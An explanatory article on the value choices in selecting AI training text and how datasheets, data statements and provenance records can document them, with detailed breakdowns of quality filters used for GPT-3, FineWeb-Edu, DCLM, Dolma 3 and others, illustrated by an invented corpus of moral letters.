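# Documenting the selection criteria for AI training data with datasheets, data statements and provenance records

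## Why choosing training text involves values

Documenting training data means recording which texts developers used to train an AI model, where those texts came from and why someone chose them. This matters most for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they acquire their knowledge, style and much of their apparent outlook from the text selected for them. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several formats for these records, including the datasheet and the data statement, which are structured descriptions that a dataset's makers publish with it. People who want such records usually reason that selecting text involves judgements others could reasonably make differently.

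### How developers train a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers run a network with no knowledge of language over an enormous body of text and adjust it so that the tokens that actually came next become a little more likely. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recent case in unusual detail. The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, which a person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need about 95,000 years to finish. Mid-training then continued the same process on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code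 and examples of following instructions.

Post-training then turns a general predictor of text into a product that answers questions and carries out tasks the way its developers want. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), the data used in post-training includes supervised datasets and human preference data. A supervised dataset pairs requests with responses for the model to imitate. Preference data records which of two responses to the same request a person liked better. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

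Post-training sets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, and some are tiny. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), researchers used a normative framework, a set of standards for how a model should behave, to build about 2,800 instruction-and-response pairs and 5,400 preference pairs, few enough for one diligent person to read. They added these pairs to an existing post-training pipeline.

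A curator is the person or team who decides which texts enter a training dataset. In pretraining, the curator mostly chooses sources and their proportions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how curators give more weight to Wikipedia, books and other well-regarded sources, remove duplicates so that the model does not memorise them, and look for data that meets safety and ethical constraints. Nobody can apply these preferences to trillions of tokens by hand, so curators use filters, which are programs that check every document against a rule and discard the ones that fail. A quality filter scores each document by how closely it resembles text that the filter's makers judged good, and keeps it if the score reaches a set threshold.

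Curators work more closely with individual examples in post-training. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which introduces software for curating post-training data, lists the usual tasks: importing material from different sources, removing duplicates, generating or rewriting examples, filtering for quality and exporting the result. Someone has to decide what a good answer looks like. Priorities also change with the training stage. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists five common aims, from better model performance to less bias and toxicity, and notes that someone selecting pretraining data may care more about efficiency than about toxicity.

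At any stage, the selection criterion is the full rule the curator uses to keep or drop texts. It includes the reasons for the rule, the examples of good text it is based on, the scoring method and the cut-off. A label such as "high-quality web text" only names the criterion.

### Why facts alone cannot define "good text"

Some of a curator's questions are factual, such as whether one document duplicates another or whether a piece of code runs. Others call for a value choice, which is a decision that ranks some texts, speakers or views above others and that facts alone do not settle. Philosophers use the word "value" loosely, and Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science*, sort its uses into four: standards for choosing, causes that sway a decision, beliefs about what is desirable, and the desirable things themselves. Curation mostly involves standards and the beliefs behind them. Elliott and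 Korf note that an institution can set up criteria for choice even if its members do not believe that what the criteria promote is desirable. A company could therefore run a filter whose ranking of texts none of its engineers would defend.

Suppose a curator wants a model to give good advice and collects letters of advice as exemplary text, meaning human writing that serves as a model of good conduct, judgement or expression. Two of the letters are to a woman who has been offered work abroad and whose father is going blind. Her aunt tells her to stay because the family that looked after her now has a claim on her, while a former teacher tells her to go because a parent's needs should not consume a child's life. Both letters are honest, kind and well written. The curator can check their grammar and even find out what became of the woman, but cannot judge which letter is more admirable without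 some view of what children owe their parents. Including both treats the two answers as deserving equal standing, which many people on either side would reject. Asking a panel of readers to vote passes the decision to the panel, and someone has to choose its members.

Social scientists have the same trouble with words like "well-being". In *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, a survey of the debate over values in science, Elliott discusses the hypothesis that people with several friends have greater well-being than people with none. Nobody can test this seemingly empirical claim without first deciding what well-being is. Elliott argues that choosing one definition over its rivals is value-laden, even if the researcher states the definition and makes the finding conditional on it.

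Like researchers, makers of filters can try to avoid the word "good" by measuring something narrower. *QuRating* (2024) presents a method that selects text by a set of intuitive qualities, with a warning that the ratings do not measure a text's social or literary value. This is more honest than a bare claim to quality, but a curator who uses the ratings has still decided that those qualities, and not literary value, should determine what the model learns from. Selecting text by its effect on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities, moves the value judgment to the choice of which abilities to test. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, chose its pretraining mix by predicting benchmark scores. Which mix scores best is a question of fact only once someone has chosen the benchmarks.

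### Selection as a form of authorship

If the choice between two letters depends on the curator's view of filial duty, the curator is somewhat like an author, despite writing nothing, because the choice determines which answers to the daughter's question the model learns from, and in what proportion. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) makes the general argument that curators decide what people in the dataset talk about, how they express it and who is speaking. It describes these as "choices about designing a world", including the values that world should encode. Any corpus is the speech of particular people with their own preferences, and a system trained on it makes predictions that fit their view of the world. People then read the system's output and pick up its patterns, so the selection affects them as well as the model.

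Rogers argues that using a convenience sample, such as whatever text the web offers, is also an act of curation. Modern training sets are still samples, although one reviewer of the paper objected that they are now large enough to be "the entire data universe". They are samples because people have unequal access to technology and unequal power to protect their privacy and copyright, and because a great deal of speech is on closed platforms.

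*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machine learning with archives, where full-time curators appraise documents against a stated mission and filter out what does not belong. At the other end of the paper's scale, developers who crawl the web indiscriminately accept other people's earlier selections without examining them. Crawled text overrepresents younger people and those in developed countries, and editors have already filtered news articles with readership in mind.

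One reasonable objection to treating curation as design comes from the researcher Yoav Goldberg, who argued that for some purposes a model should reflect how people actually use language, whatever anyone thinks of it. Rogers accepts this for research on language or on prejudice, where tampering with a representative sample would spoil the study. The argument works less well for products. People's everyday questions are mostly about time and weather, and a developer building a question-answering system would not want training data with that distribution, even if it were perfectly natural.

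A deeper objection is that human text preserves skills in a form no curator could have composed. People know how to comfort a friend or turn down a bribe without giving offence, and most could not state the rules they follow, but their letters, novels and quarrels show how it is done. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, relies on a related idea. It generally favours cultivated judgement over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate the situation at hand. It also says that ethical reasoning should draw on "the full richness and subtlety of human practice", and that moral intuitions should count as evidence even when nobody can justify them systematically.

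They discuss a model's conduct rather than the selection of training text, but their premise applies to both. If people know more about morality than they can write down as rules, a curator who picks a thousand letters passes on far more than the curator understands, including the letter writers' disagreements and second thoughts. The curator's responsibility is more like that of an anthology's editor than that of an author, who answers for every sentence.

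This seems right about how little control curators have, and it is a good reason to say that selecting differs from authoring in degree, but selecting still involves a choice of values. The aunt's letter and the teacher's may both hold wisdom the curator could never have put into words, yet the curator still chose between them. Selecting also becomes more like writing as datasets shrink, and even more so when curators generate the text. About ten trillion of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining tokens are synthetic, produced by pipelines the team built. Askell and colleagues concede that their approach is not fully neutral across ethical positions, and that once a company decides to create a model, "even inaction is a kind of action". But if part of what makes a letter admirable is hard to put into words, as they assume, part of the curator's reason for choosing it may be just as hard to document.

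### Making the choices inspectable

Since nobody can remove these choices, one response is for curators to record them in enough detail that an outsider can see what they chose, why, and with what effect. Rogers reaches this position in reply to the objection that no single set of values suits everyone. That objection is a reason not to impose one set on everybody, and the danger is greatest when companies deploy systems widely without making the data choices explicit. Dataset makers should therefore document whatever categories and demographics they used in the design. Jo and Gebru borrow two practices from archivists, writing a mission statement for the collection and keeping a running record of what curators add or exclude.

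Philosophers of science worked out much of the reasoning decades earlier. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

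Setting a filter's threshold also involves value judgments. Suppose a score gives the probability *p* that a document is suitable. Let *a* be the harm of keeping an unsuitable document and *b* the loss from dropping a suitable one. Keeping the document then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and dropping it has an expected loss of *pb*, so the curator should keep it when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping an unsuitable document is nine times worse, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the filter drops more suitable documents along with the unsuitable ones. The scores don't determine *a* or *b*, so someone has to decide how bad each mistake is, after first deciding what "suitable" means.

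Rudner's critics replied that scientists need only report the probability and can leave acceptance to others. He answered that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, which is clever but a little hasty. Douglas gives a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists make risky judgements long before the final verdict, at stages the eventual users never see. Her main example is a set of rat-liver slides from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides at different times counted different numbers of tumours, and one panel of seven had to settle its disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, which could lead to lax regulation, while one who calls them all malignant could cause needless costs to industry.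 Douglas finds the same kind of risk in decisions to keep data or discard it as unreliable, and curators of training data make much the same decisions.

Elliott thinks that letting others make decisions that involve values helps in some cases, but that researchers make far too many such decisions to hand over all of them. A developer who wanted to publish a filter's scores and let others set the threshold would face two difficulties. The scores already depend on which texts somebody labelled good, and the developer has to fix one threshold before training a model that everyone will share.

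Curation differs from science in one way that makes the curator's position harder. Douglas lets values determine how much error a scientist should tolerate, but doesn't let her see a tumour because she wants to see one. For a curator, wanting the model to give a certain kind of advice is an ordinary reason to choose a letter, so values enter curation directly as well as through the risk of mistakes.

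Rudner wanted to redefine objectivity so that scientists come closer to it by being precise about the value judgements they make. If they make those judgements unconsciously or haphazardly, he argued, part of the scientific method is out of control. Elliott has since turned this into practical advice in *Values in Science & Science in Normative Theorising*, a conversation with Nash. He proposed that scientists be open about how values may have influenced their work, let ethical principles and social priorities inform their judgements, and involve the people with a stake in the result. He called these rules of thumb and said that meeting all of them isn't enough to make a value influence appropriate. *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* (Elliott, 2020) distinguishes kinds of openness by what scientists disclose, for what purpose and to whom. For example, a record that lets an engineer rebuild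 a dataset may be useless to a reader who wants to know whose idea of good advice the dataset contains.

A decision can also be open to inspection without anyone being accountable for it. Accountability requires someone to explain the decision to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The curator of the letters could publish all thousand of them with a reason for each and an account of how the model's advice changed. A daughter who later asked that model about her father could look up exactly why it told her to stay, but she still couldn't make the curator answer to her.

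## The parts of a selection criterion

A curator can write a reason beside each of a thousand letters, but a filter has to select from billions of web pages. The reasons are then spread over six parts of the filtering process, and someone makes a value choice in each: the pool of candidate texts, the reference texts or instructions that define "good", the model that scores each page, the threshold, the share removed, and the weight that the remaining text gets in training.

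The filter OpenAI built for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, is easy to break into parts because the rule is short. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives the rule in an appendix.

### The pool

OpenAI took its candidates from 41 batches of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The batches dated from 2016 to 2019 and held 45 terabytes of compressed text. A letter that nobody had put online could not enter this pool, whatever its quality, and later filtering could not add it.

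Decisions about the pool can remove a lot of text, though they often look routine. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an English web corpus that had only 48% of its documents left before any quality rule was applied, mostly because pages in other languages had been dropped. A language rule can also favor some speakers of a language over others. *AQL-Lite* (2026) describes an Arabic pipeline that keeps only text in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. This rule removed 50 billion of the 325 billion tokens that reached it, presumably including a lot of the Arabic that people speak at home. That would be a loss for someone who wants a model to talk with Arabic speakers as they talk to each other, but it might not be for someone building a reference tool.

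Simple cleanup rules can accidentally do similar damage. The AI company Reflection tested a common set of rules about things like page length and repetition. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its carefully selected web pages on mathematics, code and science. Reflection now separates technical pages from the rest before filtering and applies different filters to them.

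### The reference texts and the score

Next, OpenAI needed examples of good text. It used Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, a corpus it had built earlier from links on the discussion site Reddit. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of whose web pages such filters remove, quotes the original rule for WebText: a page qualified if a Reddit post linking to it had at least 3 karma (roughly, votes for the post minus votes against it). The value choice is whose approval counts. A handful of Reddit users could make a page an example of good text by voting for a link to it, probably without knowing they were doing so.

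For its negative examples OpenAI used unfiltered Common Crawl, which contains plenty of good writing. The classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into two groups, therefore never saw a set of pages that anyone had judged bad. It learned to tell the reference collections from the web at large. Suppose that OpenAI showed it equal numbers of both and that its scores were well calibrated. A page's score would then be

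*s* = *r*/(*r* + *w*),

where *r* is how likely such a page is to turn up in the reference collections and *w* is how likely it is to turn up in the raw web. A score of 0.5 means that the page is equally typical of both, and a score of 0.9 means that it is nine times as typical of the reference collections. Neither number measures whether the page is true, kind or well argued.

The scoring model determines which features of a page can affect the result. OpenAI used logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each feature, and the features were word counts. Word order made no difference, so the aunt's letter telling her niece to stay with her father would have received the same score with its words shuffled. This is a sensible way to process 45 terabytes with little compute, but it selects for vocabulary, and people can use different words to say the same things.

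### The threshold

OpenAI selected documents at random but favoured documents with higher scores, whereas most filters use a fixed cut-off. For each document, it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. It kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − *s*, where *s* is the document's score. The parameter alpha, which OpenAI set to 9, controls how quickly large values become rare.

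The appendix gives this rule as a line of code for NumPy, a mathematical library, and that detail matters. The Pareto distribution in most textbooks starts at 1. Since 1 − *s* is never greater than 1, a reader who used the textbook version would conclude that the filter kept everything. NumPy's version starts at 0, and with alpha at 9 the chance that a draw exceeds some value *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives the chance that the filter keeps a document:

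P(keep) = (1 + 1 − *s*)⁻⁹ = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

The filter always keeps a document with a score of 1. At 0.9 the chance of being kept is 1.1⁻⁹, or about 42%, and a document needs a score of about 0.92 to have an even chance. A page equally typical of the web and of OpenAI's reference texts scores 0.5, which gives it a chance of 1.5⁻⁹, or about 2.6%. At 0 the chance is one in 512.

OpenAI explained that it wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike its reference texts. A fixed cut-off at 0.9 would have removed every page below that score, while the random draw lets a few of them through. When two pages have the same score and only one gets in, the draw is the only explanation. OpenAI set the draw's parameter to 9 to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText, so the pages that Reddit users had voted for helped to determine both what counted as "good" and how strict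 the filter should be.

*The Pile* (2021), an open collection of text for training language models, used the same formula with its own classifier. Its curators calculated that an alpha of 9, OpenAI's setting, would keep 6% of their web text, and an alpha of 3 would keep 24%. They chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed, not because they rated mediocre pages more highly than OpenAI did. At that setting, a page with a score of 0.5 has a 30% chance of being kept, more than eleven times its chance under OpenAI's.

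### The share removed and the weight of the rest

OpenAI's 45 terabytes shrank to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original size. A figure like this shows how severe a filter is, although it does not show what the filter removed. Reflection goes a step further and measures what it gets in return for the text it discards. It has a language model rate a sample of pages and then calculates each filter's efficiency:

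efficiency = (average rating of the kept text − average rating of all the text) / share of tokens removed.

Deleting pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero, while a good filter raises the average rating a lot and removes little. Efficiency is useful for comparing filters, but it counts the loss of any two tokens as equal if they have the same rating. The ten-thousandth copy of a product description would count the same as one of the few pages where somebody describes caring for a blind parent, if the model gave them the same rating.

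After filtering, sampling weights determine how much each dataset is used in training. For GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that "datasets we view as higher-quality are sampled more frequently", which is an unusually frank statement of a value choice. An expanded version of WebText made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training mix. On average, GPT-3 was trained on this text 2.9 times and on Wikipedia 3.4 times. The average for the filtered Common Crawl text was only 0.44, so more than half of that text was never used.

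OpenAI's record is good compared with later ones. The formula shows exactly how a score becomes a decision, but without the classifier, outsiders cannot find out what score a given page received. OpenAI had released neither its data nor its models, so *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had to study the filter using a substitute classifier built from other data.

### Two later definitions of quality

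*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data. Its preferred quality filter uses fastText, a fast classifier, with single words and pairs of neighbouring words as features. Most of the team's experiments with this classifier were about choosing the positive examples. Some of these examples were instructions and responses from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection generated by language models. The rest were posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-voted answer. The negative examples were random web pages, and the filter kept the top 10% of documents.

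*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these positive examples are mostly instructions and answers, and do not resemble an encyclopedia or a book. OpenAI treated a page as good if it resembled pages that Reddit users had recommended, whereas DCLM looks for pages that resemble helpful replies, some of its example replies being machine-generated. This makes sense if the aim is a good assistant, but it may put other kinds of writing at a disadvantage. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined strange scores from a classifier trained in the same way and suggested that they arose because news articles are common in the web text labelled as low quality and almost absent from the text labelled as high quality. If so, a careful news report could score lower because of its style.

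*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) replaced the reference texts with written instructions for a language model. It used Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Rating the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so a much smaller model was trained on 410,000 of the ratings to predict Llama's scores and tested on the other 50,000. The smaller model then scored the whole corpus, and pages with a score of 3 or more were kept. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

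In a test with small models trained on the same amount of text, this selection raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. These gains are roughly what one would expect, since the filter selects school material and both tests consist of school questions.

### What a published prompt leaves open

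FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt is a selection criterion written in words. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses it, adding only information about the language. Under the prompt, a page gets its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising. It gets a second for covering educational matters in a superficial or disorganised way, and a third if it suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fifth is for pages perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. The FineWeb team aimed at this level so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

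Any reader can apply this criterion to a text. The aunt's letter would probably fail because it introduces no key concept from a school curriculum, and so would the former teacher's letter on the other side. A reader might well object that much of what people most need to learn from each other is not on any curriculum. To make the same objection to GPT-3's filter, the reader would first have to obtain the reference collections and work out what they had in common. This is a big advantage of criteria written in words, but the prompt still leaves two important things unspecified.

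One part of the criterion is the rating model's own judgement. The prompt does not define "appropriate", "superficial" or "outstanding", so the ratings depend mostly on the meanings Llama learned from training data that Meta selected and did not release. *Open and Shut*, a blog post about open models, notes the same problem in an otherwise open corpus, where a mathematics dataset depends on Llama's annotations and nobody outside Meta can examine the text that Llama learned from. The criterion then includes an earlier curator's choices, which the later curator cannot document.

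Changing the rating model therefore changes the criterion, even if the wording stays the same. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) adapted the prompt for Hindi and used it with Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model. It also replaced the point-by-point scale with a single grade from 1 to 5. The format matters, since the FineWeb team had compared several and found that adding up points worked best. The Hindi prompt still refers to "grade school", an American term, and does not specify whose curriculum applies.

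The small model that did the filtering adds errors too. The FineWeb paper reports an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that should have been accepted with the share of acceptable pages that the model found. Llama's ratings were treated as correct, so repeating Llama's mistakes raised the small model's F1. The small model's page scores were also rounded to whole numbers before the threshold was applied, so a page with a raw score of 2.6 passed.

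The prompt also gives no reason for setting the cut-off at 3. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a later web corpus, reports that a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. FineWeb's curators explain that 3 gave the best trade-off between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests, such as HellaSwag, which measures everyday common sense. This is a proper reason, and more than many curators give. But which trade-off is best depends on how much weight each kind of test gets, and that is a value choice that no benchmark can settle.

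### A fully open pipeline

Some developers now release nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, and the institute has published the data, code and classifiers. The institute built its first corpus, *Dolma* (2024), without a quality classifier because it accepted earlier arguments against letting a model judge quality. It used hand-written rules instead, one of which removed paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but it tends to remove chat messages and a good deal of verse.

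Dolma 3 uses both methods. Its web text started as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Hand-written rules removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One fastText classifier then sorted these into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. The quality classifier's positive examples came from the same two sources as DCLM's, plus two collections of chatbot conversations.

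The team then ranked the documents within each topic and divided each ranking into 20 tiers. Instead of applying a single threshold, it drew a curve for each topic that sets how many times the model trains on the text in each tier. In the example that Ettinger and colleagues plot, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times, the maximum the team allowed. Ranking within topics compares a page about politics only with other pages about politics, so the classifier's higher scores for helpful answers can't eliminate a whole subject.

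The team chose the proportion of each subject separately. They trained many tiny models on different mixes of topics, used the results to predict how any mix would score on a set of tests, and picked the one with the best predicted average. The chosen mix contains far more science and software than the web does. On 13 of 54 tasks, a larger model trained on this mix did worse than one trained on the natural mix, though never by much.

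The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one in 80 of those the team started with. Hand-written rules early in the pipeline removed 214 billion of the roughly 249 billion documents that were dropped. The quality tiers and topic mix removed fewer than 7 billion, even though the quality classifier is the part of a pipeline that people argue about.

The most recent pipeline with this degree of openness is that of *K2-Horizon*, which MBZUAI (2026) released in September with its models, data and code. The team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three existing classifiers: FineWeb-Edu's, one based on the Explain Like I'm Five forum, and PreSelect. Fixed thresholds convert each score into one of 20 tiers, and only a document's best result counts, so a high score from one classifier is enough to put it in the top tier. Requiring all three to agree would have made that tier smaller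 and probably more uniform.

This rule matters a lot because classifiers differ in which pages they rate as good. Reflection tested two of the most popular ones on a small set of pages it had hand-picked as clearly good or clearly bad, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured how often a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, where guessing gives 0.5. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65, and FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52. Reflection's own scored 0.91, but the test favors it because it was trained on ratings from a judge model whose instructions Reflection had written. I would not conclude from this that the two older classifiers are bad at what they were built to do.

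Their makers were looking for helpful answers and school material, and Reflection was looking for something else. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which scored pages with ten different classifiers, defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining. This is a proxy for benchmark performance and doesn't measure a document's intrinsic worth.

The best threshold depends on the size of the model. Reflection sorts its English web text into 20 tiers. In its experiments, the smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. The final model was bigger than any of these, so the team kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the web tokens. That included pages in the eighth tier, which would have been too poor for every test model.

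### What a full record contains

Few developers publish as much as the Olmo and K2 teams: *What Carries Forward?* (2026) credits only ten of 27 open-weight releases with describing their processing methods. Since each part of a filter can change which texts survive, a full record of a selection criterion needs six items:

1. The reason for the rule: what the curators wanted the model to learn, and why they chose this pool of candidates. "To improve quality" is not enough, because it leaves out whose idea of quality they used.
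2. The reference examples or rating instructions, complete and in their original wording. This includes the negative examples, which shape a classifier as much as the positive ones do.
3. The scoring method, in enough detail for someone else to score a page. If a language model did the rating, the record should name the exact version and give its rate of agreement with human readers.
4. The threshold and the share removed, at every step and not only the last, with the reason for each cut-off and the weight given to the text that remained.
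5. Who decided. The GPT-3 paper credits Ben Mann and Alec Radford with collecting and filtering the data, and it also thanks the people who upvoted the pages in WebText. Both groups had a hand in the result, though only one of them knew it.
6. The measured effect on what was lost. Benchmark gains describe the text that stayed. FineWeb's makers went some way towards the other half by comparing topics before and after filtering, and found more education and history and less business, entertainment and travel. A full account would also cover whose writing disappeared, and what the model can no longer do as well without it.

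## What datasheets, data statements and provenance records capture

Curators who wanted to publish all six items could start from existing forms. Datasheets and data statements both date from 2018, and standards bodies and companies have since promoted provenance records, which trace where data came from, under what terms, and what people did to it. Nobody designed these forms for web-scale quality filters, so they suit some parts of the task better than others. Filling in all of them for the same dataset is the easiest way to see where they help.

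In an invented example, a company wants to train its chatbot on exemplary moral writing so that it gives better advice about family and work. Its team gathers 2 million essays and letters from digitised books, newspaper advice columns and public blogs. It deletes 800,000 that are duplicates, fragments or not in English. Eight employees then write a two-page guide and use it to rate 3,000 of the remaining texts from 1 to 10. The guide assigns higher scores for honesty, compassion and a willingness to put obligations to others before one's own wishes. A language model applies the guide to all 1.2 million remaining texts, and the team keeps the 50,000 with the highest scores, the most its training budget allows. The lowest score among them is 8.7.

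The overall acceptance rate of 2.5% combines two very different steps. Routine cleaning kept 60% of the pool, and the moral judgement kept about 4.2% of what remained. Of the two candidate letters about the father who is going blind, the aunt's was accepted with a score of 9.1 and the teacher's was rejected with a score of 8.4.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, just as every electronic component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The proposed datasheet has about 50 questions, grouped by the stages of a dataset's life from motivation to maintenance. It is meant to make dataset creators think harder about what they are doing and to help users judge whether a dataset suits their task.

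About a fifth of the questions bear on selection. The first of these cover why the team created the dataset, whether it had a particular task or gap in mind, who it was working for and who paid. For the invented corpus, an evasive answer about purpose would be "to improve response quality". In a full answer, the team would explain that it found the chatbot's advice glib and believes good advice comes from writers who take obligations seriously. That belief is the value choice behind the decision between the aunt and the teacher, and the team could naturally disclose it here. But the question is about the dataset as a whole, so the team could answer it honestly without mentioning the inclusion rule.

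A later question is whether the dataset contains all possible instances or is a sample from a larger set. If it is a sample, the team should describe the larger set, state whether the sample represents it, and explain why if it does not. To answer properly, the team has to compare the 50,000 texts it selected with the pool of 2 million. It might find that letters advising someone to leave home make up half of the family letters in the pool but only a tenth of those in the selection. However, the team can avoid this comparison by writing, truthfully, that the dataset contains all the texts that met its standard.

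The questions about collection cover the sampling strategy, including the probabilities if sampling was random. OpenAI's formula for GPT-3 would be an excellent answer. They also cover who took part, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how much they were paid. The questions about preprocessing cover any cleaning or labelling, including the removal of instances, as well as whether the team saved the raw data and whether others can get the software it used.

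Gebru and colleagues suggest saving raw data for unforeseen uses. A more pressing reason to save the raw data behind a selected corpus is that if the company deletes the 1.95 million texts it rejected, nobody can repeat the selection with a different guide, and nobody who examines the dataset will come across the teacher's letter.

For its sampling strategy, the team could simply write "High-quality texts were selected". The passive verb leaves out who selected them and the adjective leaves out why. A full answer would be more like this:

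> We deleted 800,000 of 2 million texts because they were duplicates, fragments or not in English. A language model (name and version attached) rated the rest using our guide (also attached). We kept the top 50,000, which put the cut-off at 8.7 out of 10. We stopped at 50,000 because of our training budget. Eight of us rated 3,000 of the same texts, and the model's score was within a point of our average for 81% of them. We have stored the rejected texts and will share them with researchers.

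The form doesn't require the cut-off, the reason for it or the text of the guide, so a team could answer every question and still leave them out, though a conscientious team would include them.

Gebru and colleagues want teams to read the datasheet questions on composition, collection and preprocessing before they begin each stage, and to answer them when they finish it. They hope that people will change their plans once they see what they will have to explain. A team that expects to have to explain an unrepresentative sample might look more closely at a guide that takes one side in an old argument about duty. Teams can skip questions that don't apply and should answer as many of the rest as they can. In a sample datasheet for a collection of film reviews that others had built, Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not know the answers to some questions.

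They revised the questions for about two years, partly by watching product teams at technology companies try to answer them. This led them to reword the questions to discourage yes/no answers. Many still begin as yes/no questions but add a request such as "If so, please provide a description." Without that request, the team behind the invented corpus could simply answer "yes" when asked whether it had removed any instances, and readers wouldn't learn which 1.95 million texts it had removed.

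In the trials, product teams were more likely to answer questions about law and ethics when they were spread among the relevant stages, so Gebru and colleagues removed the separate section on them. After consulting lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about facts. People who fill in forms evidently respond to small differences in wording and layout, which is a reason to care about what the questions leave out.

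Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because nobody has to reflect when a program writes one. This objection seems right for the reasons behind a selection, but less convincing for facts about the data. A program could count the 50,000 texts and list their sources, probably more reliably than a tired engineer. But only the eight employees know why they put obligations first, and they may not know it clearly until they try to write it down.

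Datasheets also have a weakness when applied to frontier developers. Gebru and colleagues write that some questions are "less relevant for product teams creating internal datasets for training proprietary models", but they do not specify which. That is reasonable for a question such as how outsiders can contribute to the dataset. But companies train the most widely used chatbots largely on internal datasets, and any of them could decide that the question about sampling strategy is less relevant too. Gebru and colleagues did not mean to exempt companies altogether, since they report that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying out datasheets inside their product teams. An internal datasheet may well make engineers think about their choices, but it does not inform the people who use the chatbot.

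### Data statements

Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, borrowed their idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers are expected to describe their study participants. They worried that developers build language technology on one group's speech and then use it on another's. In one of their scenarios, an American hospital builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets and shares it with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, where it works badly. One component had learned to recognise English from edited American and British text, so it discarded most of the Nigerian tweets as non-English. A description of that component's training text would have warned the staff in Abuja.

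A data statement is mostly about people. It covers the language variety, the speakers (including writers), the annotators who label the data, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. But it opens with the curation rationale, in which curators state which texts they included and their goals, both in the original collection and in any later narrowing. Bender and Friedman think this rationale can be especially important for datasets "too large to thoroughly inspect by hand", which include every pretraining corpus.

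The annotator section of a data statement records the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of the annotators and of whoever wrote the annotation guidelines. Bender and Friedman ask for these details because, they argue, people's "social address" affects their experience of language, and therefore what they perceive in the texts they label. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a remark is hateful or a letter compassionate, so the label depends partly on which of them the project hired.

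One of their sample data statements describes about 19,000 tweets with hate speech labels, some from 1,065 crowdworkers and others from 16 experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. Thirteen of the experts were women, and for 12 of them Danish was the only native language, although the tweets were in English. These details don't make the labels wrong, but they let a reader ask whether people with other politics or another first language would have labelled the same tweets as hate speech.

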